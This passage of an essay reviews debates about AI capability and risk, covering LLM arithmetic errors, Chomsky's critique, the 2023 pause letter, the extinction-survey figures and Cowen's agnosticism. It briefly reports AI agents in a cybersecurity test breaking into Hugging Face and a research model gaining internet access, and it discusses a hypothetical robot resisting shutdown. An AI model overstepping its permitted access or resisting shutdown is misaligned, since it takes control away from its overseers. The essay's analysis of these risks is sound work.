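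Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of errors by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 92.4% by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first, the model misaligned the numbers, as if it had added a zero to the end of one. In the second, it got a close carry wrong, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. In 10 + 19, for example, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway gets 39. Several models seemed to have a fixed chance *p* of failing at each close carry, so their chance of getting all *n* right was (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries, so a model with a 2% chance of failing at each would get them all right about 74% of the time.

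GPT-5 added numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three digits. It reads digits in groups of three, and having one or two left over seems to cause errors. A child who had learned to add would not have this trouble. These models look more like they use an error-prone method for addition than like they have learned the rule, which is close to what Chiang wrote about GPT-3.

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code. It did much better than the other models, but it sometimes failed to run code or miscopied the result. Chiang's remark about unreliable programs with reliable tools was therefore true of these models, although running code removed most of the errors.

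### Chomsky's argument about explanation

Chiang thought a chatbot's knowledge was blurred, while Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull thought it was the wrong kind of knowledge. They gave the example of letting go of an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation also gives the cause, gravity, and covers cases that nobody has observed. They considered the mark of intelligence to be the ability to say "what is not the case and what could and could not be the case", as quoted by the blog Jabberwocking. They believed that a program that only learns which words tend to follow others cannot do this, and that its predictions would always be "superficial and dubious".

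One of their examples was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". English speakers know it means that other people can't reason with John. A program working from statistics might well interpret it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, which is the meaning of "John is too stubborn to talk".

Nothing in the essay indicated that anyone had tried the sentence on ChatGPT, so readers did. A member of the discussion site MetaFilter, in the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), asked ChatGPT what the sentence meant, and it correctly answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions. Aaronson reported in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that ChatGPT also seemed to get it right, though he was testing whether it could tell a full sentence from a fragment. The sentence is a stock example in linguistics, so ChatGPT's training data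 may have included an explanation of it. But the essay's prediction, hedged with "may well", was about what the program would answer, and it was wrong.

Aaronson, who was working for OpenAI by then, dismissed the essay's other complaints too. He said that of course a program will learn falsehoods if someone trains it on false data. The essay also called ChatGPT amoral because it wouldn't take a position on the ethics of making Mars habitable, but Aaronson pointed out that OpenAI had trained it to avoid controversy.

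A commenter called Michael replied that Aaronson had missed the point, because the essay was about capacities and ChatGPT only appeared to interpret sentences. Aaronson answered that, in that case, programmers were using models that only seemed to write working code. Aaronson counted a capacity as real if it reliably produced results. Michael thought the cause also mattered, because a program that only appears to understand may fail when conditions change.

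Sceptics disagreed about the essay. The linguist Emily Bender, one of the best-known AI ethics critics, thought it was irrelevant whether people are born with a universal grammar. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Chomsky against her and others in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*.

### Impossible languages

The essay's most testable claim was about language. Chomsky has long argued that people are born with a universal grammar, which allows some kinds of rule and excludes others. Rules in human languages work on phrases, so a speaker can replace "John" with "the man next door" without changing the rest of the sentence. A rule that put "not" after the third word of every sentence would be easy to state, but no known language has one. Linguists call a language built on such rules impossible. In the early 1990s, according to *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), researchers tried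 to teach Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages, both Berber and Epun, an invented language with impossible rules. He learned Berber readily but could not learn some of Epun's rules.

Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, we could learn nothing from the programs about why human languages are the way they are.

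Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by altering English text to create impossible languages and training small GPT-2 models on each version. In one, the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural appeared a fixed number of words after the verb. Models learned possible languages more efficiently, reaching lower perplexity in fewer steps, and did worse with agreement rules that involved counting. Further experiments in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also found a difference.

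The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had never compared a counting rule with one based on phrases, which is the contrast Chomsky cares about. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues more broadly that a good model of a human learner shouldn't learn any impossible language easily. Language models did poorly on randomly shuffled text but learned several other impossible languages easily. Their poor results on shuffled text are weak evidence that they learn as humans do, because shuffling destroys information about what comes next, so any predictor would do worse on it.

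The general claim of "equal facility" was therefore wrong. The evidence still favours Chomsky on the separate question of whether language models learn in anything like the way children do.

### Mathematics as a test

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was very quick to check and highly unlikely to have come from brute force.

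These results are hard to fit with either essay. Chiang compared ChatGPT's writing to filling in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours, but an average of what people had written about Erdős's conjecture would hardly have been a disproof. Chomsky and his co-authors denied that such programs could establish what is not the case, which is what a disproof does. In his 2025 interview, Chiang still maintained that language models were not becoming capable of "actual reasoning" and that the problem seemed fundamental to their architecture. That claim about ability has turned out to be wrong, as has the essay's "always".

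The systems of 2026 have had far more training in working through problems step by step than the ChatGPT of early 2023, so both essays describe the chatbot of their time better than they predict its successors. The immediate predecessors of the 2026 systems could also write proofs while getting long additions wrong, so success in advanced mathematics doesn't show that a model has the simpler skills a person would need first.

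Philosophers still disagree about whether language models understand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts Chiang's comparison but argues that compression may be how a model forms internal representations of its subject, so the comparison can't show that it has none. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that all compression is sensitive to some structure, since even a zip file exploits patterns in the text without grasping its subject. The useful question is whether a language model has picked up relations between things in the world or only relations between words. GPT-5's trouble with leftover digits points to relations between words only, while the disproof of Erdős's conjecture points to relations between things in the world. A single model may well pick up both, depending on the task.

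### What an alignment researcher would reply

If Chiang and Chomsky were right about what chatbots could not do, much of the case for existential risk would fail. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it can plan. A model that only makes a blurry copy of what people have written would copy more accurately as it grew, but it could not outwit those people. The danger would then come from people trusting a bad product.

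An alignment researcher would answer that the argument requires competence but not understanding. Wiener's war-game machine could ruin a country without knowing what a country is. A system that performs well for reasons nobody can explain, then fails where nobody expects, is a further reason for concern. Bie and colleagues, writing about arithmetic rather than extinction, reached the related conclusion that today's models have weaknesses people cannot fully anticipate, and that correcting these one at a time is unlikely to make the models reliable.

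Domenic, a software developer who replied to Chiang on his own blog, borrowed another answer from "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous alignment writer Janus. Knowing that a system was trained to predict text doesn't tell us what it has become, just as knowing that evolution selects for producing offspring tells us little about human conversation. On this view a language model simulates characters, and ChatGPT's polite assistant is one of them. Domenic conceded that this might be comforting, since a simulator resembles the imagination and needn't have goals. The worry is how detailed the characters could become, and what they would do if someone let them act.

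Chiang also had an objection that doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. Years earlier he had said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, a remark Klein quoted in his column on Sydney. In 2025 he told Crockett that he disliked the phrase "the alignment problem" because it presents the question of how to build a good society as a technical one. He asked whether anyone would want ExxonMobil to have an AI that did exactly as it was told, and doubted that any company would buy an AI that ignored its instructions and did what was best for the world.

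Alignment researchers can accept nearly all of this. An obedient AI in the wrong hands is dangerous, and no algorithm will determine who should control it. But in his question, Chiang assumes that the AI obeys, which researchers don't yet know how to guarantee. His example of large corporations behaving worse than most of their employees also resembles the problem Wiener described, since a company that pursues a measurable target such as profit can do things that few of its employees would choose.

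## The pause letter and the ten per cent extinction figure

Three weeks after Chomsky and his co-authors argued in *The New York Times* that chatbots could not really think, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking companies to stop building more powerful ones. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that published it, dated the letter 22 March 2023, but it became news only on 28 and 29 March.

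At the same time, the public heard in a newspaper column, a talk and a television interview that AI researchers saw a substantial chance, usually put at 10%, that AI would wipe out humanity. The claim rested on only 162 researchers' answers to a narrower question.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". OpenAI had recently written that independent review might be important "at some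 point" before it trained future systems, and the signatories replied that the time had come.

The demand was narrower than many people assumed. Companies could keep selling the systems they already had, and most research could continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the call affected only a very small pool of developers. The signatories also wanted lasting changes, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm.

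The pause letter cited as precedents technologies that societies had restrained, such as human cloning. The *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) announced the letter alongside an item on the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition. In these 1945 documents, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb urged the American government not to use it on Japan without warning.

The best-known signatories outside AI research were Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang. Leading researchers signed too, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, whose signature Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, some signatures were false, including those of Yann LeCun and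 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the Future of Life Institute then began to verify signatures. The letter now has 31,810 signatures.

### From propaganda to loss of control

Most of the public argument was about one paragraph of the letter. It begins with the claim that AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and continues with four questions.

The letter's first question is whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", which anyone who had used ChatGPT could picture. The next is whether to "automate away all the jobs", which extends to everyone the familiar fear that some people will lose their work. In both questions, people are still in charge and the machine is a tool they might use badly.

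The third question introduces "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so the machines are now presented as rivals. The fourth is whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The signatories then insist that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions.

The letter's worries all depend on AI being "human-competitive". A machine that matches people at general tasks can write their propaganda and do their jobs, so perhaps it can also run their affairs. But the letter doesn't explain why a capable machine would take or keep control against people's wishes, a question alignment researchers had spent years on. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could no longer win games. The letter's footnotes list several works on the subject, including a report on whether AI will seek power,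 but readers who skipped them saw a series of increasingly large worries with no argument connecting them.

This probably helped the letter gather signatures, since someone who cared only about jobs could sign it without believing its warning about nonhuman minds. It also made the letter easy to attack, as critics soon showed.

### The survey behind the figure

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's launch. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading conferences, and 738 replied at least in part, a response rate of 17%, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). To keep the survey short, the group put different questions to different people, chosen at random. Three of the questions concerned catastrophe:

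- **A very bad future.** Respondents imagined machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median respondent gave 5% to the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly half (48%) gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it 0%.
- **Extinction or disempowerment from AI.** Respondents estimated the chance that progress in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it in a comparable state of "permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 149 answers was 5%.
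- **Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control.** Respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median of 162 answers was 10%.

The ten per cent figure comes from the control question, which oddly got a higher estimate than the general question. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggested that the cause might be chance, or people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

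By the definition of a median, at least half of the 162 gave 10% or more. But a sample of that size has a wide margin of error. For a share near one half, it is about

±1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ ±8 percentage points.

Even if the people who replied were typical of the rest, the share of researchers who would give at least 10% might have been anywhere from 42% to 58%.

### How the wording changed

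Ezra Klein's column "This Changes Everything" appeared on 12 March 2023. Klein had spent time with AI developers since moving to the San Francisco area in 2018, and he described them as living with "an altered sense of time and consequence". In the passage reposted in Friendly Letter's *Ezra Klein on AI*, he quoted the control question word for word and correctly gave its median as 10%. He didn't mention the 5% median for the broader question. He then asked whether his readers would work on a technology they thought had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, leaving out the possibility of disempowerment, which the survey question had included.

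Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, brought the figure to a different audience. Their organisation was best known for its campaigns against social media. In January 2023 they took calls from people inside the AI laboratories, as Harris recalled in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). They turned the callers' concerns into a talk, "The A.I. Dilemma", and gave it to the heads of institutions and news organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The Center for Humane Technology's web page for the recording, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists as its first point that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". This wording generalises from the 162 respondents to AI researchers as a whole and leaves out outcomes other than extinction.

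In the talk, Harris and Raskin also argued, without relying on the survey, that a technology which confers power starts a race, and that the race ends in tragedy unless the competitors coordinate. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had put much the same idea into their mathematical model ten years earlier. Harris and Raskin added a comparison with social media, where companies competing for attention had already done harm that nobody had managed to undo.

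In their best-remembered line, though, they asked whether you would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it told you there was a 10% chance that "everybody goes down" (transcript in The Singju Post). Engineers estimate the chance of a crash from test flights and accident records, and nobody has such records for a technology that doesn't yet exist. The comparison still has some force, because it would also be wise not to board a plane whose engineers could only guess at the risk.

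On 24 March Harris and Raskin repeated the image in a *New York Times* article that they wrote with Harari. Lohre's *Zisiga Mukulu for NYT article* reproduces the opening, which restored the mention of disempowerment, in parentheses, but introduced new errors. The article described "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", though AI Impacts had chosen people for their conference papers, regardless of employer. It credited half of those surveyed with a 10% estimate that only 162 people could have given. It also left out the inability to control AI, so it described the broader question, whose median was 5%.

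In the NBC interview transcribed in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, Lester Holt gave the most careful version of the claim, telling viewers that nearly half of the researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That matches the 48% figure from the question about a very bad future. Raskin then repeated the aeroplane comparison.

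The figure came from a real survey, and the errors in repeating it were small and mostly made it sound more certain and more dramatic. AI Impacts kept a list of places that had cited the survey, including *The Economist*, *Vox*, *Politico* and three pieces in *The New York Times* besides Klein's column and Harari's article.

### What later surveys found

AI Impacts repeated the exercise in the autumn of 2023 with researchers from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The medians hardly moved:

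| What AI Impacts asked about | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% | 5% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 10% | 10% |
| The same from AI, within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% |

The control question again got the higher figure, this time from a much larger sample, so the difference is probably due to the wording rather than chance. Together, the two surveys suggest that the typical researcher put the risk at 5% or a little more. The average is higher because some people gave very large numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 average for the broad question as 16.2%. It also reports an average of 50.5% on an adapted version of that question, which was put to the audience at a Harvard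 event about AI risk. That audience had chosen to attend, so it is a very different sample from the researchers.

Many people suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitations did not mention risk, about 95% of the people who began the 2023 survey finished it, and those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result.

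The estimates may not be accurate, and Grace doesn't claim much for them. She thinks they prove that confidence in safety is far from universal among AI researchers, contrary to what many people had assumed. She also conceded that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Another research team got extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower by first giving people examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace thinks this effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

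In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander found another reason for caution when he compared the surveys' other forecasts with what had happened since. ChatGPT appeared within four months of the 2022 survey's close and, according to his judges, passed five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, but an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture in less than three. The researchers tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress, but this doesn't tell us whether they also underestimated its danger.

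*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of exactly 10% to the 2023 survey's broad question, and that their answers varied far less than the human ones. The models were probably repeating their training text, in which people had cited that number for three years, so their agreement adds nothing to the researchers' original guesses.

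In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced a podcast by saying that people had moved on. By September the 10% figure was back. Evan Hubinger, who had called Bing's chatbot "aggressively misaligned" and now led alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also revived the aircraft comparison, and explained that in AI labs the figure can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty".

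Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the percentage makes a claim with no data behind it sound scientific. That criticism is fair, although Shendruk then restated Hubinger's forecast as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", when the quotation just above said "within the next decade". In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Answers about what to do are easier to interpret than probability estimates, because respondents know their own preferences.

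### Yudkowsky's article and the White House

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March 2023 *Time* published his article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He argued that if, under anything like present conditions, anyone built an AI much more intelligent than people, the most likely result would be that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wrote that countries should track the specialised chips used for training and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

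The article came up at the White House briefing the next day, 30 March. Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert had predicted that everyone would die without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre remarked on Doocy's delivery, and the room laughed. She then said that the government already had a process for dealing with AI's risks and opportunities.

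Yudkowsky had been making this argument for most of two decades, mainly to readers who already followed the subject. It reached the briefing room through one blunt sentence in a general magazine, without his reasoning. He had predicted deaths if someone built a superhuman AI, but Doocy described them as the result of failing to pause.

### The AI ethics critics' case

The first work the letter cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Its title compares such a model to a parrot because it strings words together by probability without regard to their meaning. The four researchers named on the paper distanced themselves from the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype"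 had overshadowed them.

They objected that companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data to build their products and concentrating power in a few hands, and that the letter dealt with none of this. They also argued that talk of "digital minds" made people trust chatbots too much and hid who was responsible. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," the four wrote. They attributed this misplaced focus to longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and associated the institute with a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people.

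They also rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever the companies build, arguing that the race was a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation could change. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products produce. They wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants subject to automated border controls and artists whose work companies had taken.

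Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also raised a practical objection. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". She also said that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. It gave about $4.2 million in 2021.

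The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the letter's questions one at a time. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* sets each of three speculative harms against one that was already happening:

| Subject | The letter's fear | The problem Narayanan and Kapoor saw |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Propagandists use AI to flood the internet | People rely on careless AI text: 41 of 77 AI-drafted articles on the news site CNET contained errors |
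| Work | AI replaces every job | Companies use artists' work without payment and gain power over workers |
| Safety | Humanity loses control of its civilisation | Hackers manipulate assistants that have access to people's data and other software |

They argued that the difficult part of propaganda had always been getting people to see the lies, not writing them. On jobs, they thought exam scores were weak evidence of a model's usefulness at work. They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that advertises its target by exaggerating its powers, and feared that companies would use it as an excuse to deny outside researchers access to their models.

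They also thought a pause would not work. Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to make, whereas language models were getting cheaper by the month, and a compressed model of roughly GPT-3's class already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant.

The two sides in this last disagreement were partly talking about different models. Containment was indeed hopeless for the small models that people had already downloaded, because nobody could recall them. But the letter was aimed at the next and largest systems, which only a handful of companies could afford to train, and it is at least possible to police a pause among so few. Mitchell's complaint about the undefined threshold was more damaging to the letter, because nobody can verify compliance with an undefined limit.

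The critics were right about accountability, but the danger that worried the signatories could still be real. A company can be fully responsible for a system it can't control, as the owner of an escaped tiger is. The exchange over jobs also looks different in 2026. "Human-competitive at general tasks" was an exaggeration in March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on Landsburg's economics questions, but it is much closer to true of systems that Jason Furman would choose over 20 trained or trainee economists.

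### The signatories' answers and a single sentence

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that people should take both the short-term and the long-term risks seriously. He added that citing a paper meant only that it supported the sentence that cited it, not that its authors backed the letter. That is the normal rule for references, although "Stochastic Parrots" was an awkward paper to cite in a letter about powerful minds.

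On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a statement short enough to avoid most of these arguments. The Center asked people to agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed, including Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Goudarzi (2023).

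Altman had not signed the pause letter, which he thought lacked technical detail about where to pause. The new statement set no deadline and did not ask anyone to stop work, so the heads of the leading laboratories could sign it and continue theirs. After 30 May, nobody could plausibly claim that only people outside the industry feared extinction.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied the same day that history suggests the people who control a technology are more dangerous than the technology itself. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* adds that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which suits the companies. It also argues that such letters let executives decide who counts as an expert. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real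 Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists the harms critics would rather discuss, including wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography.

Self-interest can't account for all the signatures. Executives do have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but Hinton had just quit his job at Google and Bengio worked at a research institute. Critics also claimed that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, but experiments have since found little sign of this among readers.

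### No pause in 2023, and two halts in 2026

No laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but he presented this as the company's own schedule. Google announced in May that its next large model, Gemini, was in training. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in March, the same month he signed the letter, and launched it in July.

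Six months after the letter was published, Tegmark told *The Guardian* that many company leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race with one another and unable to stop alone. He thought the letter had still succeeded in making it respectable to voice fears that people had kept to themselves. His account of the race fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. If every team loses six months, their order stays the same, but if only the leader stops, a less careful rival may take the lead. Mati made a similar point in 2023 in *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, judging that a pause by a few individual laboratories would probably have done harm, while hoping that humanity would get better at pausing together.

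The institute's "Statement on Superintelligence" of September 2025 goes further than the letter's six-month pause. It calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

In 2026, OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its work twice. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. A month earlier, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The second halt ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI explained that November in "Managing frontier AI risk" that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.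 The company now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Narayanan and Kapoor could call these security failures, which they had warned about in 2023. But they had pictured outsiders hijacking an assistant, and at Hugging Face the agents themselves were the intruders. That is a small case of the loss of control that the letter's last question raised. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board eleven days before the second halt, wrote that if companies build superintelligence without better methods of alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it".

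The halts fell well short of what the signatories had wanted. They lasted eleven days and two weeks instead of six months, and they applied to a single company, which decided for itself when to start again. They do show, contrary to one objection from 2023, that a laboratory in a race can stop, at least when the stop is short and its own systems have just given it a reason.

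## Tyler Cowen and Noah Smith on human extinction

In the same month as the pause letter, Tyler Cowen argued that nobody could stop AI development, and that thinking about it would settle little because nobody could see far enough ahead. The letter's signatories had assumed that humanity could stop and think. Cowen, like Caplan, is an economist at George Mason University, and he writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, the judge in Caplan's bet. The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted his essay in May 2023 and introduced it as the best yet on the subject.

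Earlier in March, the economist and blogger Noah Smith had also told his readers not to panic. Cowen thought nobody could know what AI would do, while Smith thought he knew that language models could only talk. By early 2026 Smith was publicly explaining what he had got wrong, but Cowen had hardly changed his view.

### Cowen's argument in five steps

Cowen (2023) wrote his essay as a reflection on history, but the argument inside it runs roughly like this:

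1. Radical change is coming anyway. For as long as most Americans can remember, their country has dominated the world and technology has not changed radically. Cowen called this living in a bubble "outside of history". AI will end the technological calm, and events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance.
2. Nobody can foresee where radical change leads. No one at the start of printing guessed that it would help bring about both the scientific revolution and Mao's Red Book, and nobody foresaw the effects of fire or fossil fuels either. Anyone redoing history would still choose the printing press.
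3. Every specific scenario is therefore unlikely, including extinction. The right attitude is "radical agnosticism", and extinction by AI is a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".
4. A halt would hand the lead to China. Cowen saw no prospect of an international agreement, since governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.
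5. So "we should take the plunge", while still working on alignment, as people work to improve any technology. Cowen had paid for some of this work through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

He also answered the aeroplane comparison that Harris and Raskin were making famous. He imagined readers asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground is not an option, because the calm is ending whatever anyone does about AI, and that people can only choose whether to get something in return for the upheaval.

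Most of the argument over the essay was about the third step, which goes from "nobody knows" to "probably not". The fourth step doesn't depend on the third. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 30% could still believe that China would build the technology if America stopped, and reluctantly agree with Cowen about what to do.

Cowen also disliked the alternative for political reasons. He discussed AI risk on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk that May and reposted the programme's summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*. According to the summary, he argued that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state.

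### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander named the third step the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution). He defined it as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He wanted to answer the strongest version of Cowen's case but had trouble working out what that was, so he tried three versions.

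Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions very rarely kill everyone. Humanity has survived all of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a base rate near zero. Alexander replied with a different base rate. About a dozen times, he wrote, a species like ours has given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the new species wiped out the old one, so the rate is near 100%. He didn't think either number settled anything. The answer depends on which comparison is used, and Cowen had not argued for one over another. Caplan had run into a similar problem with his 95%, but he could correct himself when GPT-4 took his exam.

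Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is one possibility among very many. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion, settle on Venus or kill us. A list of a hundred possibilities would put the chance of death at 1%, and thinking of a hundred more would halve it, but nobody would find that reassuring.

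The last version was that an unproven danger counts as no danger. Alexander recalled doctors early in the Covid pandemic saying there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

He estimated the chance of human extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen had given no number, only the word "distant", which might mean 33%, 5% or 1%.

Alexander wrote that if you know nothing at all about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. This rule works for a single yes-or-no question but fails for several outcomes that exclude one another. Someone equally ignorant about whether AI will kill everyone, enslave everyone or make everyone rich would have to give each outcome 50%, for a total of 150%. So Alexander can't get a probability from ignorance any more than Cowen can, and his 33% came from years of thinking about the question.

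### A hundred scenarios at one per cent each

Even if Cowen is right that every specific future is unlikely, his conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, each with a 1% chance, and ten of them end in catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then

10 × 1% = 10%,

which happens to be the figure the public was hearing from Klein, Harris and Raskin. Poker works the same way. Any particular five-card hand has a chance of about one in 2.6 million, yet nearly half of all hands contain at least a pair. To show that catastrophe is unlikely, Cowen would have to show that few of the hundred futures are catastrophic, and he had said that nobody can foresee such things.

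The best defence of Cowen is that nobody can draw up the list reliably. What counts as one scenario? "An engineered virus kills everyone" could be a single entry, or five entries for five kinds of virus. If the person making the list gives every entry the same weight, the splitting changes the answer:

| How the list is drawn up | Catastrophic entries | All entries | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
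| The original list | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Each catastrophe split into five versions | 50 | 140 | 36% |
| Each harmless future split into five versions | 10 | 460 | 2% |

The world is the same in every row. Cowen also gave a reason to expect the error to lean towards pessimism. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so stories of destruction are easier to tell, and people who keep talking about the future will keep thinking of new disasters. Hardly anybody describes in detail a future in which things muddle along, so a list written by people who have discussed catastrophe for twenty years would probably look like the second row.

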